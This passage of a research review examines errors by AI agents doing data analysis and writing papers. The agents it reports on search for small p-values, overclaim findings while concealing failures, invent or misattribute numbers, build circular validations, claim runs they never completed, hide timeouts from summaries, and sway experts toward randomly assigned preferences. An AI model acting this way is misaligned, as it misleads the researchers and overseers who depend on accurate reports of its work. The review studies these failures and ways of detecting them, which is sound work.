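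Rewolinski and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 published datasets. Its positive conclusions passed both checks on five, including the data on referees and red cards that the 29 teams had analysed. On another five it failed both because its average answer was "no", which may be correct. A user who ran the agent only once could have received a "yes" on any of the 11.

The remaining dataset concerns student-teacher ratios in schools. The average answer was 55.8, high enough to pass the Yes check, but the overlap of 0.28 was too high for the conclusion to count as stable. A dataset about mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but an overlap of only 0.10, so its conclusion counts as stable and positive. The checks can be generous, since few readers would call an average of 53.5 out of 100 a finding.

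In some runs the agent reported a strong relation in shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues read these analyses and found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. The second error is the same as in the best-of-20 problem, except that the agent selected by p-value instead of accuracy score.

Asking the agent how certain it is doesn't replace the repeated runs. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different analyses would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its estimates and the actual share was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

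Shuffling every column produces data with no structure, which is probably easier to recognise than a real dataset in which only the effect of interest is missing. When the researchers instead used artificial data with an effect that explained 1% of the variation as the comparison, the agent answered yes on that data for the red-card and mortgage questions, and both conclusions no longer passed. One of the supposedly harmless changes, swapping the column names at random, is also debatable, because a competent analyst who trusted the names could test the wrong column.

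### Hunting for small p-values

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured the search for significance more directly in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test fixed in advance would give a p-value of 0.05 or less in 5% of such datasets. The agents reported a p-value that low in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

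By the same arithmetic as for the 20 unrelated genes, an agent that ran independent tests and reported the best would need about 15 tests to reach a rate of 54% and about 41 to reach 88%. The agents don't work exactly this way, but the figures give a sense of how much searching they do without accounting for it in their p-values. The request also matters, because asking for a compelling finding means asking the agent to select one. An agent given a fixed question might search much less.

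The agents sometimes corrected their p-values for multiple tests. Gunsilius and colleagues found that the corrections did not solve the problem, because the agents had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

Their own remedy uses the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. After the agent has chosen an analysis with p-value u, they run the code for that analysis on many random subsamples of the data. They sort the subsamples into those that give a p-value of at most u and those that give a larger one. The agent then works through some subsamples of each kind from the beginning. Let a₁ be the share of favourable subsamples in which it chooses the same analysis again, and a₀ the share of the others. The corrected p-value is

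u a₁ / [u a₁ + (1 − u) a₀].

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the corrected value is still u. Suppose the agent reported p = 0.03 and chose the same analysis in 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The corrected value is then 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194) = 0.085, which is no longer significant at 0.05. In the simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

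On real data, the agents behaved less consistently. Gunsilius and colleagues gave them data from a well-known minimum-wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

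Telling an agent to search for support can also change its conclusion more than its estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares 20 runs under neutral instructions with 20 in which the agent had to pick, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of the neutral runs and 18 of the others. It quoted a decision rule it had set in advance in half of its conclusions under neutral instructions, but in only 2 of 20 when told to look for support. In one of those 20 runs, it presented a p-value of 0.10 as favourable evidence by pointing to the size of the estimate.

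In 5 of 20 runs, Codex adopted a rule that a significant result for either of two coefficients would count as support, compared with 1 of 20 runs under neutral instructions. For two independent tests, each still at the 0.05 level, this rule raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to 9.75%.

The correction by Gunsilius and colleagues requires the agent to repeat its work many times. In some of their experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. The method doesn't cover time series or spatial data. It also assumes that the researcher's instructions are fixed, so it can't correct for a person who keeps rewording the request until a result appears. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent truthfully describes the analysis it carried out, which Agent Laboratory's paper on the artificial dataset would not have met.

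## Overclaimed conclusions in agent-written papers

Papers that agents write without supervision often misdescribe the work behind them or draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Two large evaluations found this by different methods. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reported overclaiming in 78.1% of 800 research runs. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reported that only 21 of 135 agent-written papers passed an integrity check and that none met every condition scientists had set. However, one model did far better than the rest on integrity, and both evaluations rely on language models as judges.

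### How AutoResearchEval labels a run

Fei and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Prentis AI, built AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks drawn from published papers in seven fields. The agent receives a summary of earlier research and a question that research left open, but not the paper's method or results. It then searches the literature, runs experiments, writes a report and reviews that report without human help. In 30 of the tasks the agent has a score to improve, while in the other 70 it gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer to an answer.

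Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task once. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI.

Experts first read complete run records, wrote down what went wrong, and grouped the failures into 45 patterns, such as invented citations or missing baselines. Three experts then labelled the same 50 runs and revised the definitions over five rounds, until their labels agreed closely (kappa = 0.85). A judge agent built on Claude Opus 5 labelled all 800 runs. It could read the code, logs, data and report, and rerun calculations. It described every problem it found in its own words before assigning each one to a pattern.

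On the 50 runs the experts labelled, the judge agreed with them fairly well (kappa = 0.75). A single model call that saw only the transcript reached 0.53, so access to the files helped, as it did for the auditor of the two AI scientist systems. Measured against the experts' labels, 85.4% of the judge's findings were correct, and it found 80.7% of what the experts had found. These are averages over all 45 patterns. Fei and colleagues don't report how well the judge did on overclaiming or any other single pattern.

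### What the 78.1% counts

The judge found overclaiming in 78.1% of runs, or about 625 of 800. In each of these, the agent exaggerated its findings at least once while concealing negative results or failed attempts. The judge also found circular validation in 69.0% of runs and metric misalignment in 68.1%, and one run can count toward all three. It recorded 12,712 labels, almost 16 per run, and only 4.9% of them were for overclaiming.

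The judge's instructions probably raised these rates. They required it to cover 25 to 40 distinct issues in every run, and an automatic checker sent back analyses that were too thin. A judge with such a quota will report slightly overstated sentences as well as fatal flaws. The rates are good evidence that some overclaiming is common, but they don't show how often a paper's main conclusion is wrong.

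DeepSeek-V4-Pro overclaimed when it compared a standard object detector with one that uses wavelets, which split an image into coarse and fine detail. On the usual accuracy score for detectors, which runs from 0 to 1, the standard version scored 0.0152 and the wavelet version 0.1495. The judge put a usable detector well above 0.5. In its report, the agent claimed a "9.8× improvement" and strong evidence that wavelets help. The ratio is correct, but neither detector works, and the wavelet version had 1.5 times as many parameters, which might explain part of its lead. The agent did admit in its results file that the absolute scores were low, so this is more a case of exaggeration than of concealment.

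The example of circular validation comes from GLM-5.2, which had to learn from noisy observations how a system changes over time. The observations came from Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with the equations

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F,

where F is a constant, in this case 8. The agent's script already contained these equations and the value 8. It started from the exact starting values of the test cases, used the same time step as the program that had generated them, and got an error of exactly 0. The best published error was 0.21. The agent had also estimated F from the observations, at 8.004, but its script replaced any estimate close enough to 8 with 8. The observations therefore had no influence on the predictions, and the perfect score shows only that the same equations give the same numbers twice.

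Circular reasoning is harder to spot when there is no score. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers to compare private companies with cooperatives. It set the reliability of payments at 0.72 for the companies and 0.90 for the cooperatives, then found that cooperatives include more farmers. In its own review, the agent wrote that its assumptions had produced the gap. The judge classified this run under a different pattern, "honest-but-hollow" output, although the conclusion is just as circular.

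The example of metric misalignment is debatable. Claude Sonnet 5 studied the use of digital technology by small British firms and reported a gap of 24 percentage points between neighbouring size classes. The judge objected that the original paper had measured prediction error, which the agent never calculated. But the agent had not received the paper's method or results, so unless the question itself implied a prediction, nothing in its input indicated which measure the judge expected. Fei and colleagues write that they judge open-ended tasks by the rigour of the process rather than by agreement with the published result, yet this verdict seems to depend on the published measure. Some of the 68.1% may therefore be reasonable answers to vague questions.

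### Flaws the agent found itself

The most common pattern, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent found a severe flaw while reviewing its own work and delivered the report without fixing it. In one run, an agent forecast the heating and cooling needs of buildings and reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network was barely better than predicting the average every time, which suggests that its training had failed. The agent wrote in its review section that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

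The warning appears in the body of the report but not in the abstract. Fei and colleagues suggest that the harness could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this. All runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, so some agents may have left flaws in place because they were close to a limit.

Overclaiming was among the ten most common patterns for all eight combinations. The frequency of invented results varied much more. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. Evidently, a model can overstate its findings even if it rarely invents data.

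### Three gates for a follow-up paper

Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers. One follow-up is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, and a description of everything the new paper must contain, including the rules of conduct the judge will use to grade it. It has no time limit, and the harness restarts it up to five times so it can check and improve its work. It then submits a paper with code and logs.

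The judge answers a list of specific questions for each of three gates:

- Integrity covers whether the paper describes the work truthfully. For example, every reported number must trace to an entry in the logs.
- Completeness covers the required files and records, such as a plan written before the evaluation.
- Sufficiency covers the scientist's own conditions for success, such as a method that needs less data than the old one.

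A paper passes a gate only if it passes every question in it. Of the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 did not match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. It also passed on integrity, but no paper was sufficient. The completeness gate partly measures record-keeping, since 128 papers lacked adequate files or records. It is more telling that 83 papers missed at least one of the scientific targets.

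False claims of completed work can start with a faulty check. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script listed them at only one. The agent then built its completeness check from that list instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs finished, although the agent had never started four planned runs.

Misleading comparisons or conclusions, the category closest to overclaiming, appear in only 21 of the 135 papers (16%). Neither this figure nor the 78.1% is a general rate of overclaiming, and the gap between them is too large to come from the choice of models alone. Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both evaluations, and 3 of its 15 papers fell into the category. A more likely reason is that Lee and colleagues told the agents the rules in advance and gave the judge narrow questions without a quota.

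### Eleven papers, four papers and none

The table shows the results by model. The last three columns count papers out of 15, converted from the published percentages where necessary.

| Model | Integrity questions passed | Passed integrity | Passed at least 90% of integrity questions | Passed at least 90% of sufficiency questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 3 |
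| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All-or-nothing grading magnifies the differences at the top. A paper faced about 18 integrity questions on average. If a model passes each question with probability p, independently of the others, it passes all of them with probability

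p¹⁸.

By that calculation, 67% of GPT-6 Astra's papers would pass, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 5.5 and less than 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The actual shares were 73%, 27% and 0%. A lead of about seven points on single questions was enough for GPT-6 Astra to have nearly three times as many passing papers as Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of the failures are also minor. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed all the verdicts on the 135 papers. One paper failed a question because it reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine, and another because it reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The missing repetition would change few readers' minds. But strict grading can't explain why some models had no passing papers, because six still had none when Lee and colleagues required papers to pass only 90% of the questions. Those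 six models failed at least a third of the questions.

The results will date quickly. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the integrity questions and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 90.4%.

### Invented numbers and misattributed ones

When a paper contains an unsupported number, the agent may have invented it or taken a real number from the wrong experiment, condition or statistic.

AutoResearchEval describes a case in which an agent invented data. MiniMax-M3 was combining the results of several trials that had measured weight gain, but its tools couldn't read one paper's data, which were in images. The agent wrote assumed averages into its code, called this step a reconstruction, and calculated the combined effects from them, including a p-value of 0.047.

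Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a misattributed number in a follow-up paper on quantum computing. The paper reported that its new method had a fidelity of 0.9992, where 1 means the computer reaches exactly the intended state. In the agent's files, 0.99920 is the result of the unconstrained baseline. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an average error and the result of a single run as the average of three. The agent in the eye-disease study mostly copied its numbers accurately, even when the numbers themselves were wrong.

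Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the 135 submissions to see which kind of unsupported number is more common. They excluded 45 that were not results, such as chosen settings. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right source and 47 only to a wrong one, and they could not find the remaining 6. Numbers traced only to a wrong source therefore make up 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%), or 81% after correcting for how they drew the sample. They conclude that most unsupported numbers in these papers are real but misplaced.

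That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by shifting the last digits of 1,351 reported numbers, 87% of the shifted values also occurred somewhere in the files, or 72% without counting bulk data. Even if all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented, most would still have had a "wrong source". One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds, a match that could easily be a coincidence. The fidelity of 0.99920 is much more convincing because it has the right kind of label and belongs to the method the paper compares against.

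For the same reason, a program can't check a paper by searching the files for each number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that also compares the words around the number, C, with the words that label the entry in the file, E. The score is

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|),

so it rises with the number of shared words and falls if either text is long. For instance, if the sentence has four relevant words, the label has three, and they share two, the score is 2 / √(5 × 4) = 0.45. The program accepts a number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of ten slightly altered versions of that number.

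One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and the program accepted the number because it found 0.87487 under a label with the same words. Another paper reported an encoder's result as 0.1000. The program found that value 24 times but rejected the number because the best match was a configuration setting.

Of the 85 labelled numbers that the program accepted, 78 were traceable. But it accepts only about a quarter of all results, and most of those it rejects are also traceable, so a rejection is not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, shown the same excerpts as the human labellers, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program.

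### GPT-6 Astra as judge of its own papers

The judge in *Into the Unknown* was GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best results. It graded every paper four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed. Lee and colleagues checked these verdicts against the opinions of the scientists who had proposed the follow-ups. Each scientist received three anonymous papers, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and commented on whether they met the goal, their main weaknesses, and how they compared with the original paper.

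The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' points about whether the papers met the goal. The grading questions covered 94% of the 133 weaknesses the scientists named, and the judge agreed with 83% of those. The questions covered 75% of the scientists' 73 points about scientific quality, and the judge agreed with 64% of those.

This check leaves three doubts:

- None of the papers was by GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the judge favours its own work.
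- The scientists mostly supplied criticisms. Agreement with criticisms shows that the judge finds real flaws, but a judge that failed every paper would agree with them too.
- Nobody asked the scientists to trace numbers to logs, which is a large part of the integrity gate.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked for favouritism by having a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and questions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Both ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order, which is some evidence against favouritism. But the sample is small, and the second judge ran in a different harness.

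The program that traces numbers, which uses no language model, accepted on average 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven models. It accepted only 14% for Claude Opus 5.5, despite that model's good integrity score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge looked mainly at a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly.

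They also argue that the program recognises traceable numbers equally well for every agent, and that the differences therefore reflect the papers. That can't be right for GPT-6 Astra. If 92% of the accepted numbers are correct, as in the labelled sample, the program recognised at least 70% of Astra's traceable numbers, compared with about 35% in the labelled sample as a whole. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from clearer labels in its files.

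GPT-6 Astra's lead on integrity is probably real, since it came out ahead under two quite different methods. The total of 21 passing papers is less reliable, because a different judge would probably have passed more.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote those papers assessed the agents' results. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

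These authors knew their subject better than a model judge could be expected to, and the agents could not have looked up the answers because the papers were unpublished. But two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. As Lee and colleagues point out, the authors also set no criteria before they saw the attempts, so their own solution may have shaped what they expected. Rejecting an attempt for lack of progress is also not the same as finding that it failed an integrity check, since an agent can describe its work accurately without having found anything worth publishing.

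## Which errors execution catches and which need a human reader

The researchers who rejected the agents' work on their NeurIPS questions knew the subject thoroughly. Many errors don't require such a reader. Python stops by itself when a column is missing, and one line of code would have caught all 41 failures in the Higgs analysis in which the event weights were zero. The table sorts the main errors by the least demanding step that would reveal them:

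- an exception, which occurs by default
- a runtime check, if someone has stated the expectation
- a second run with altered data or settings
- a comparison of the report with the run record
- knowledge from outside the data

A few classifications are based on direct tests, such as RADAR's check on joins. Most are inferred from how the error arises, and "unsure" marks those with limited or conflicting evidence.

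| Error | What reveals it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a missing column or file | Exception | Python can't carry out the instruction. |
| Tables combined without a matching rule | Runtime check | Pairing two five-row rankings by rank can't produce 25 rows, and RADAR stopped such a merge. |
| Repeated measurements treated as separate people | Runtime check | A program can count repeated identifiers if someone has stated that each row should be a different person. |
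| Same patient in the training and test sets | Runtime check | A program can compare the two lists of patients. |
| Metres per second read as kilometres per second | Runtime check | An upper limit on distance stops a script that puts a nearby galaxy 42,800 Mpc away. |
| All event weights set to zero | Runtime check | The weights have to add up to more than zero. |
| Conclusion that depends on one outlier | Second run | Leaving out the sixth patient raised the p-value from 0.001 to 0.62. |
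| Gravitational waves missing from a spectrum | Second run | A different gravitational-wave strength leaves the curve unchanged. |
| Time steps too coarse | Second run | Smaller steps change the result. |
| Search for a small p-value | Second run (unsure) | Shuffled data exposed some searches, but an agent may behave differently on data without any structure. |
| Choice of experiment by its test score | Run record (unsure) | The logs contain the rejected experiments, but a model that read them was right in only 70% of cases. |
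| Undisclosed change of dataset | Run record | The code loads different data from those the paper describes. |
| Real number attached to the wrong method | Run record | The agent's files list the fidelity of 0.9992 under the baseline. |
| Circular validation | Run record | The agent's script already contained the equations that had generated the test data. |
| Eyes with a value of exactly 0 left out | Outside knowledge (unsure) | A run with a different cohort size exposes the disagreement but not which cohort is right. |
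| Calendar quarter used for the fiscal quarter | Outside knowledge | The date column covers both periods. |
| Column that a hospital fills in after admission | Outside knowledge | Someone has to know when the hospital records the value. |
| Past support that lowered the recorded costs | Outside knowledge | The test patients' costs reflect the same support. |
| Hazard ratio per letter read as per line | Outside knowledge | The number is correct, so the reader has to know which scale eye researchers use. |
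| Rank test where the average matters | Outside knowledge | Both tests run, and only the user knows which quantity matters. |
| Claim too strong for the result | Outside knowledge (unsure) | The files contain the low scores, but a reader has to know what a useful score would be. |

### Where the boundary lies

Running a script tests whether the interpreter can carry out its instructions. Assertions added to the script can also test anything a program can count or compare, such as the number of rows, the range of a column, the unit attached to a number, or whether two sets share patients. An assertion misses any error that satisfies its condition. For example, a check that ages fall within a plausible range catches −9 used as a code for missing data, but not 99.

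Suppose two companies have identical revenue files, but one ends its fiscal year in December and the other in January. An agent filters both files for the calendar quarter. The answer is right for the first company but wrong for the second, whose last fiscal quarter ran from November to January. No test of the code or the numbers can distinguish the two cases, because the code, the output and every row count are the same.

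Execution also can't catch a poorly chosen statistical test or a misleading conclusion. The servers' response times are the same whether the engineer cares about the average or the whole distribution, and detection scores of 0.0152 and 0.1495 are the same whether the agent reports a "9.8× improvement" or reports that neither detector works.

Errors that come from missing knowledge become easier to catch once someone writes that knowledge down. After a researcher labeled the late columns in LeakBench, a simple program could delete them. Instructions have a similar effect. When Zhang and Coston specified the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the models wrote suitable code in 99% to 100% of responses.

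The agent may still not check whether the instruction suits the data. Zhang and Coston's simplest procedural instruction was to train only on people who received no intervention. As in the healthcare task, that works only if there are enough untreated people and they are otherwise comparable with the rest. Of the responses with suitable code, 2.4% from the older models and 21.1% from the newer ones mentioned at least one such assumption. An analyst who gave the wrong instruction would usually get working code without a reminder of what it assumes.

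### What a second run can settle

Rerunning an analysis with a changed input shows whether the result depends on that input, but a person still has to decide whether it should. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received the same election data, described as coming from the United States, Venezuela, or an unspecified country. Because the numbers were identical, any consistent difference between the analyses must come from the description.

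Such a difference may be justified, since an analyst with good reason to distrust a country's vote counts might examine them more closely. The paper concludes that an agent may update on prior knowledge as a careful analyst would, or may, in some settings, reason toward a conclusion it already favours.

In the reverse test, Gunsilius and colleagues hid the source of the well-known minimum-wage data by changing the variable names, scales, years and proper nouns, then ran Claude again. It chose its analysis about 1.01 times as often when the result was favourable, which is statistically indistinguishable from no selection. This makes it less likely that Claude had avoided selection only because it recognised a famous dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that Claude models resist selection in general.

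### The report and the record

A reader can find some errors only by comparing the agent's account with its files. In *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, a post on the blog Marginally Interesting, a practitioner describes an agent that added a 30-second limit to a simulation without being asked. Nine of 20 cases ran out of time, and the agent left that out of its summary. If the slow cases were also the difficult ones, the remaining 11 would give too favourable a picture. The practitioner suspects that models trained to write software treat the absence of error messages as success. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the failures in the earlier evaluations.

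An agent can also misdescribe its code. In one of Zhang and Coston's tests, a language model trained a predictive model on all calls to a child-welfare hotline, including those that had led to services for the family, then claimed that the predictions gave the risk if nobody opened an investigation. When the request explained how decisions affect outcomes, 8.1% of the older language models' responses contained a misleading claim of this kind, compared with 2 of 1,350 responses from the newer ones.

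The newer models' explanations were often informative even when their code had the wrong target. Without a hint, 86 of 150 child-welfare responses acknowledged the problem but didn't solve it, and 63 of those 86 warned that the predictions were not what the task needed. Reading these explanations would have revealed the flaw, which the accuracy score did not show.

A reviewer who reads only the numbers can also miss bias. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, the instruction to look for support barely changed the distribution of estimates but reversed many of one agent's verdicts. A reviewer would need both the estimates and the conclusions to see that the instruction mainly affected the verdicts.

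### Fifty analysts and an agent with a random preference

Errors that require outside knowledge fall to the person who asked for the analysis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about this division of work: the agent writes code and gives advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The randomised study that Zhang and Coston cite tested this assumption. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published it in October 2026 under the title *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

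Fifty specialists in causal inference, the estimation of causes and effects from data, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four analytical decisions and then recommend what to do with the programme. For each decision, a coin toss selected one of two defensible options, and the agent had to argue honestly for it. The specialists didn't know that the agent had been assigned a preference.

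In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts' options included measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. To compare farms, they could adjust for differences between them or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. The other two decisions were which farms to cover and how to weight them.

On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The share was 92% for the outcome measure, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for the choice of farms, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report. Chance alone would give 50%. If the agent settled a share f of the choices and the analysts agreed with it half the time in the rest, then

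f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86,

and f is 0.72. This matches the published effect of 72 percentage points.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports on analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. The high overall rate therefore doesn't come only from people who had no opinion.

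The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. The p-value was 0.069 in the main analysis and 0.037 without adjustments, but TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that both come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, leaving neither clearly below 0.05.

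The four earlier choices could still affect the recommendation by changing the numbers. The analysts' target was a 3% to 4% rise in productivity. If the programme raises yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs per hectare by 3%, yield per unit of cost rises by only 1.05 / 1.03 − 1 = 1.9%. The programme therefore meets the target if productivity is measured as yield per hectare but misses it if measured as yield per unit of cost, although both calculations are correct. In an exploratory analysis, the random preferences on the four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

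The analysts' own accounts often concealed this influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A reader of these justifications would have little reason to suspect that a coin toss had influenced the choices.

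The study suggests that when several analyses are defensible, an expert's approval is weak evidence of an independent decision. It does not show that 86% of errors get past experts, because both options were defensible and accepting the agent's argument was not a mistake. An analyst in a hurry also had little reason to resist. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and the result had no consequences for a real farm.

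### Do people find the errors?

None of these studies planted known errors in an agent's analysis and measured how many of them human reviewers found with and without the code. In the closest equivalent, a model audited the two AI scientist systems and was right in 51% of cases when it had only the paper and 74% when it had the logs and code. Zhang and Coston cite earlier research in which analysts used explanations together with code and data to verify an AI-assisted analysis, but didn't measure whether a misleading explanation would deceive anyone.

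The trial in which 50 analysts worked with an agent provides only weak evidence. Three of them made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of 11 analysts who had chosen to work without an agent. Those 11 also took longer, a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. Mediafax warns that the groups aren't comparable, because those who worked alone had less experience on average. The figures also count only errors in finished analyses, so they don't show whether the 50 analysts caught any of the agent's mistakes along the way.

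People can do badly when an AI's suggestion is plainly wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments that Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released in July 2026. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong, participants gave more answers, their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. But the participants were not reviewing a data analysis, and an analyst with access to the files has more ways to check a suggestion.

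There is better evidence that people who know the subject can improve an analysis. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 29 human teams on 17 prediction challenges from industries such as insurance, healthcare and manufacturing. The researchers put some of the useful information in images, text or other files, so that a standard model trained on the main table would do poorly. Three agent tools using Claude Opus 4.7 would have ranked 9th, 10th and 11th.

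The strongest teams used AI for coding but chose the direction themselves. They worked out why models failed, used industry knowledge to build variables, and decided which models were likely to work on new data. Several teams tried autonomous agents first and then abandoned them. The comparison favours people, though, because the teams had ten days and the agents had ten minutes per challenge. The agents scored well above the median team, partly because teams got zero for any challenge they skipped. Every team was free to use AI, so the ranking doesn't show how well people would have done without it.

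### Review by a second model

A second model can read far more run records than an expert has time for. The practitioner on Marginally Interesting set up a separate agent to challenge results and look for other explanations. It raised good objections, but he had to watch the first agent and often start the review himself. Instructions alone helped less. He repeatedly told the agent to describe code that he couldn't see on his screen, and he estimates that it failed to do so 80% of the time.

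How well a model reviews depends heavily on what it knows to look for. In Zhang and Coston's tests, none of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, wrote suitable code for the healthcare or child-welfare task without a hint. Opus 4.8 also judged the newer models' code, using a rubric that described the problem and listed acceptable procedures. The rubric supplied the outside knowledge that Opus 4.8 had failed to apply when it wrote the code itself. With it, the model nearly always agreed with one of the researchers about whether the code had the right target, but agreed less well on some questions about the explanations.

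Access to the files also helps. In AutoResearchEval, a judge agent with that access agreed with the experts more closely than a model that saw only the transcript. But even a competent reviewer can miss selective reporting if it sees one analysis at a time. In the minimum-wage example, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the agents' analyses and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound, but GPT-6.1-Sol had been nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable.

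These findings are compatible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) explains that in an ordinary review, the reviewer assesses whether the reported analysis is valid but often can't tell whether the researcher picked it from many because it supported a preferred conclusion. To determine that, the reviewer needs the rejected analyses or a series of new runs like those of Gunsilius and colleagues.

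### Why the error rates don't form a ranking

The seven evaluations produced headline rates from 41% to 100%, but these rates don't show which errors are most common. The table lists what each rate measures.

| Error and evaluators | Rate | Standard | Model | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread data and other silent errors, Yan and colleagues | 41.8% of delivered results | Answer key | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Mostly fixed |
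| Wrong decision after a test, Miao and colleagues | 41.7% of runs on hard tasks | Answer key | GPT-5.4 | Fixed, with an open choice of method |
| Leakage, Bao and colleagues | 10 of 10 runs | Availability label for each column | GPT-6 Astra | Fixed, without a stated prediction time |
| Missing eyes, Wu and colleagues | 7 of 17 completed runs | Published analysis | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed outcomes, with the plan open in about half the runs |
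| Wrong curve, Rawat and Flek | About 47% of runs without documentation | Reference curve | Unclear, possibly GPT-4o-mini | Fixed |
| Choice of the weakest experiment, Ziming Luo and colleagues | 49% of trials with swapped test scores | Known ranking | Older models | Choice among five experiments |
| Overclaiming, Fei and colleagues | 78.1% of runs | Rubric and model judge | Eight combinations of model and harness | Mostly open |

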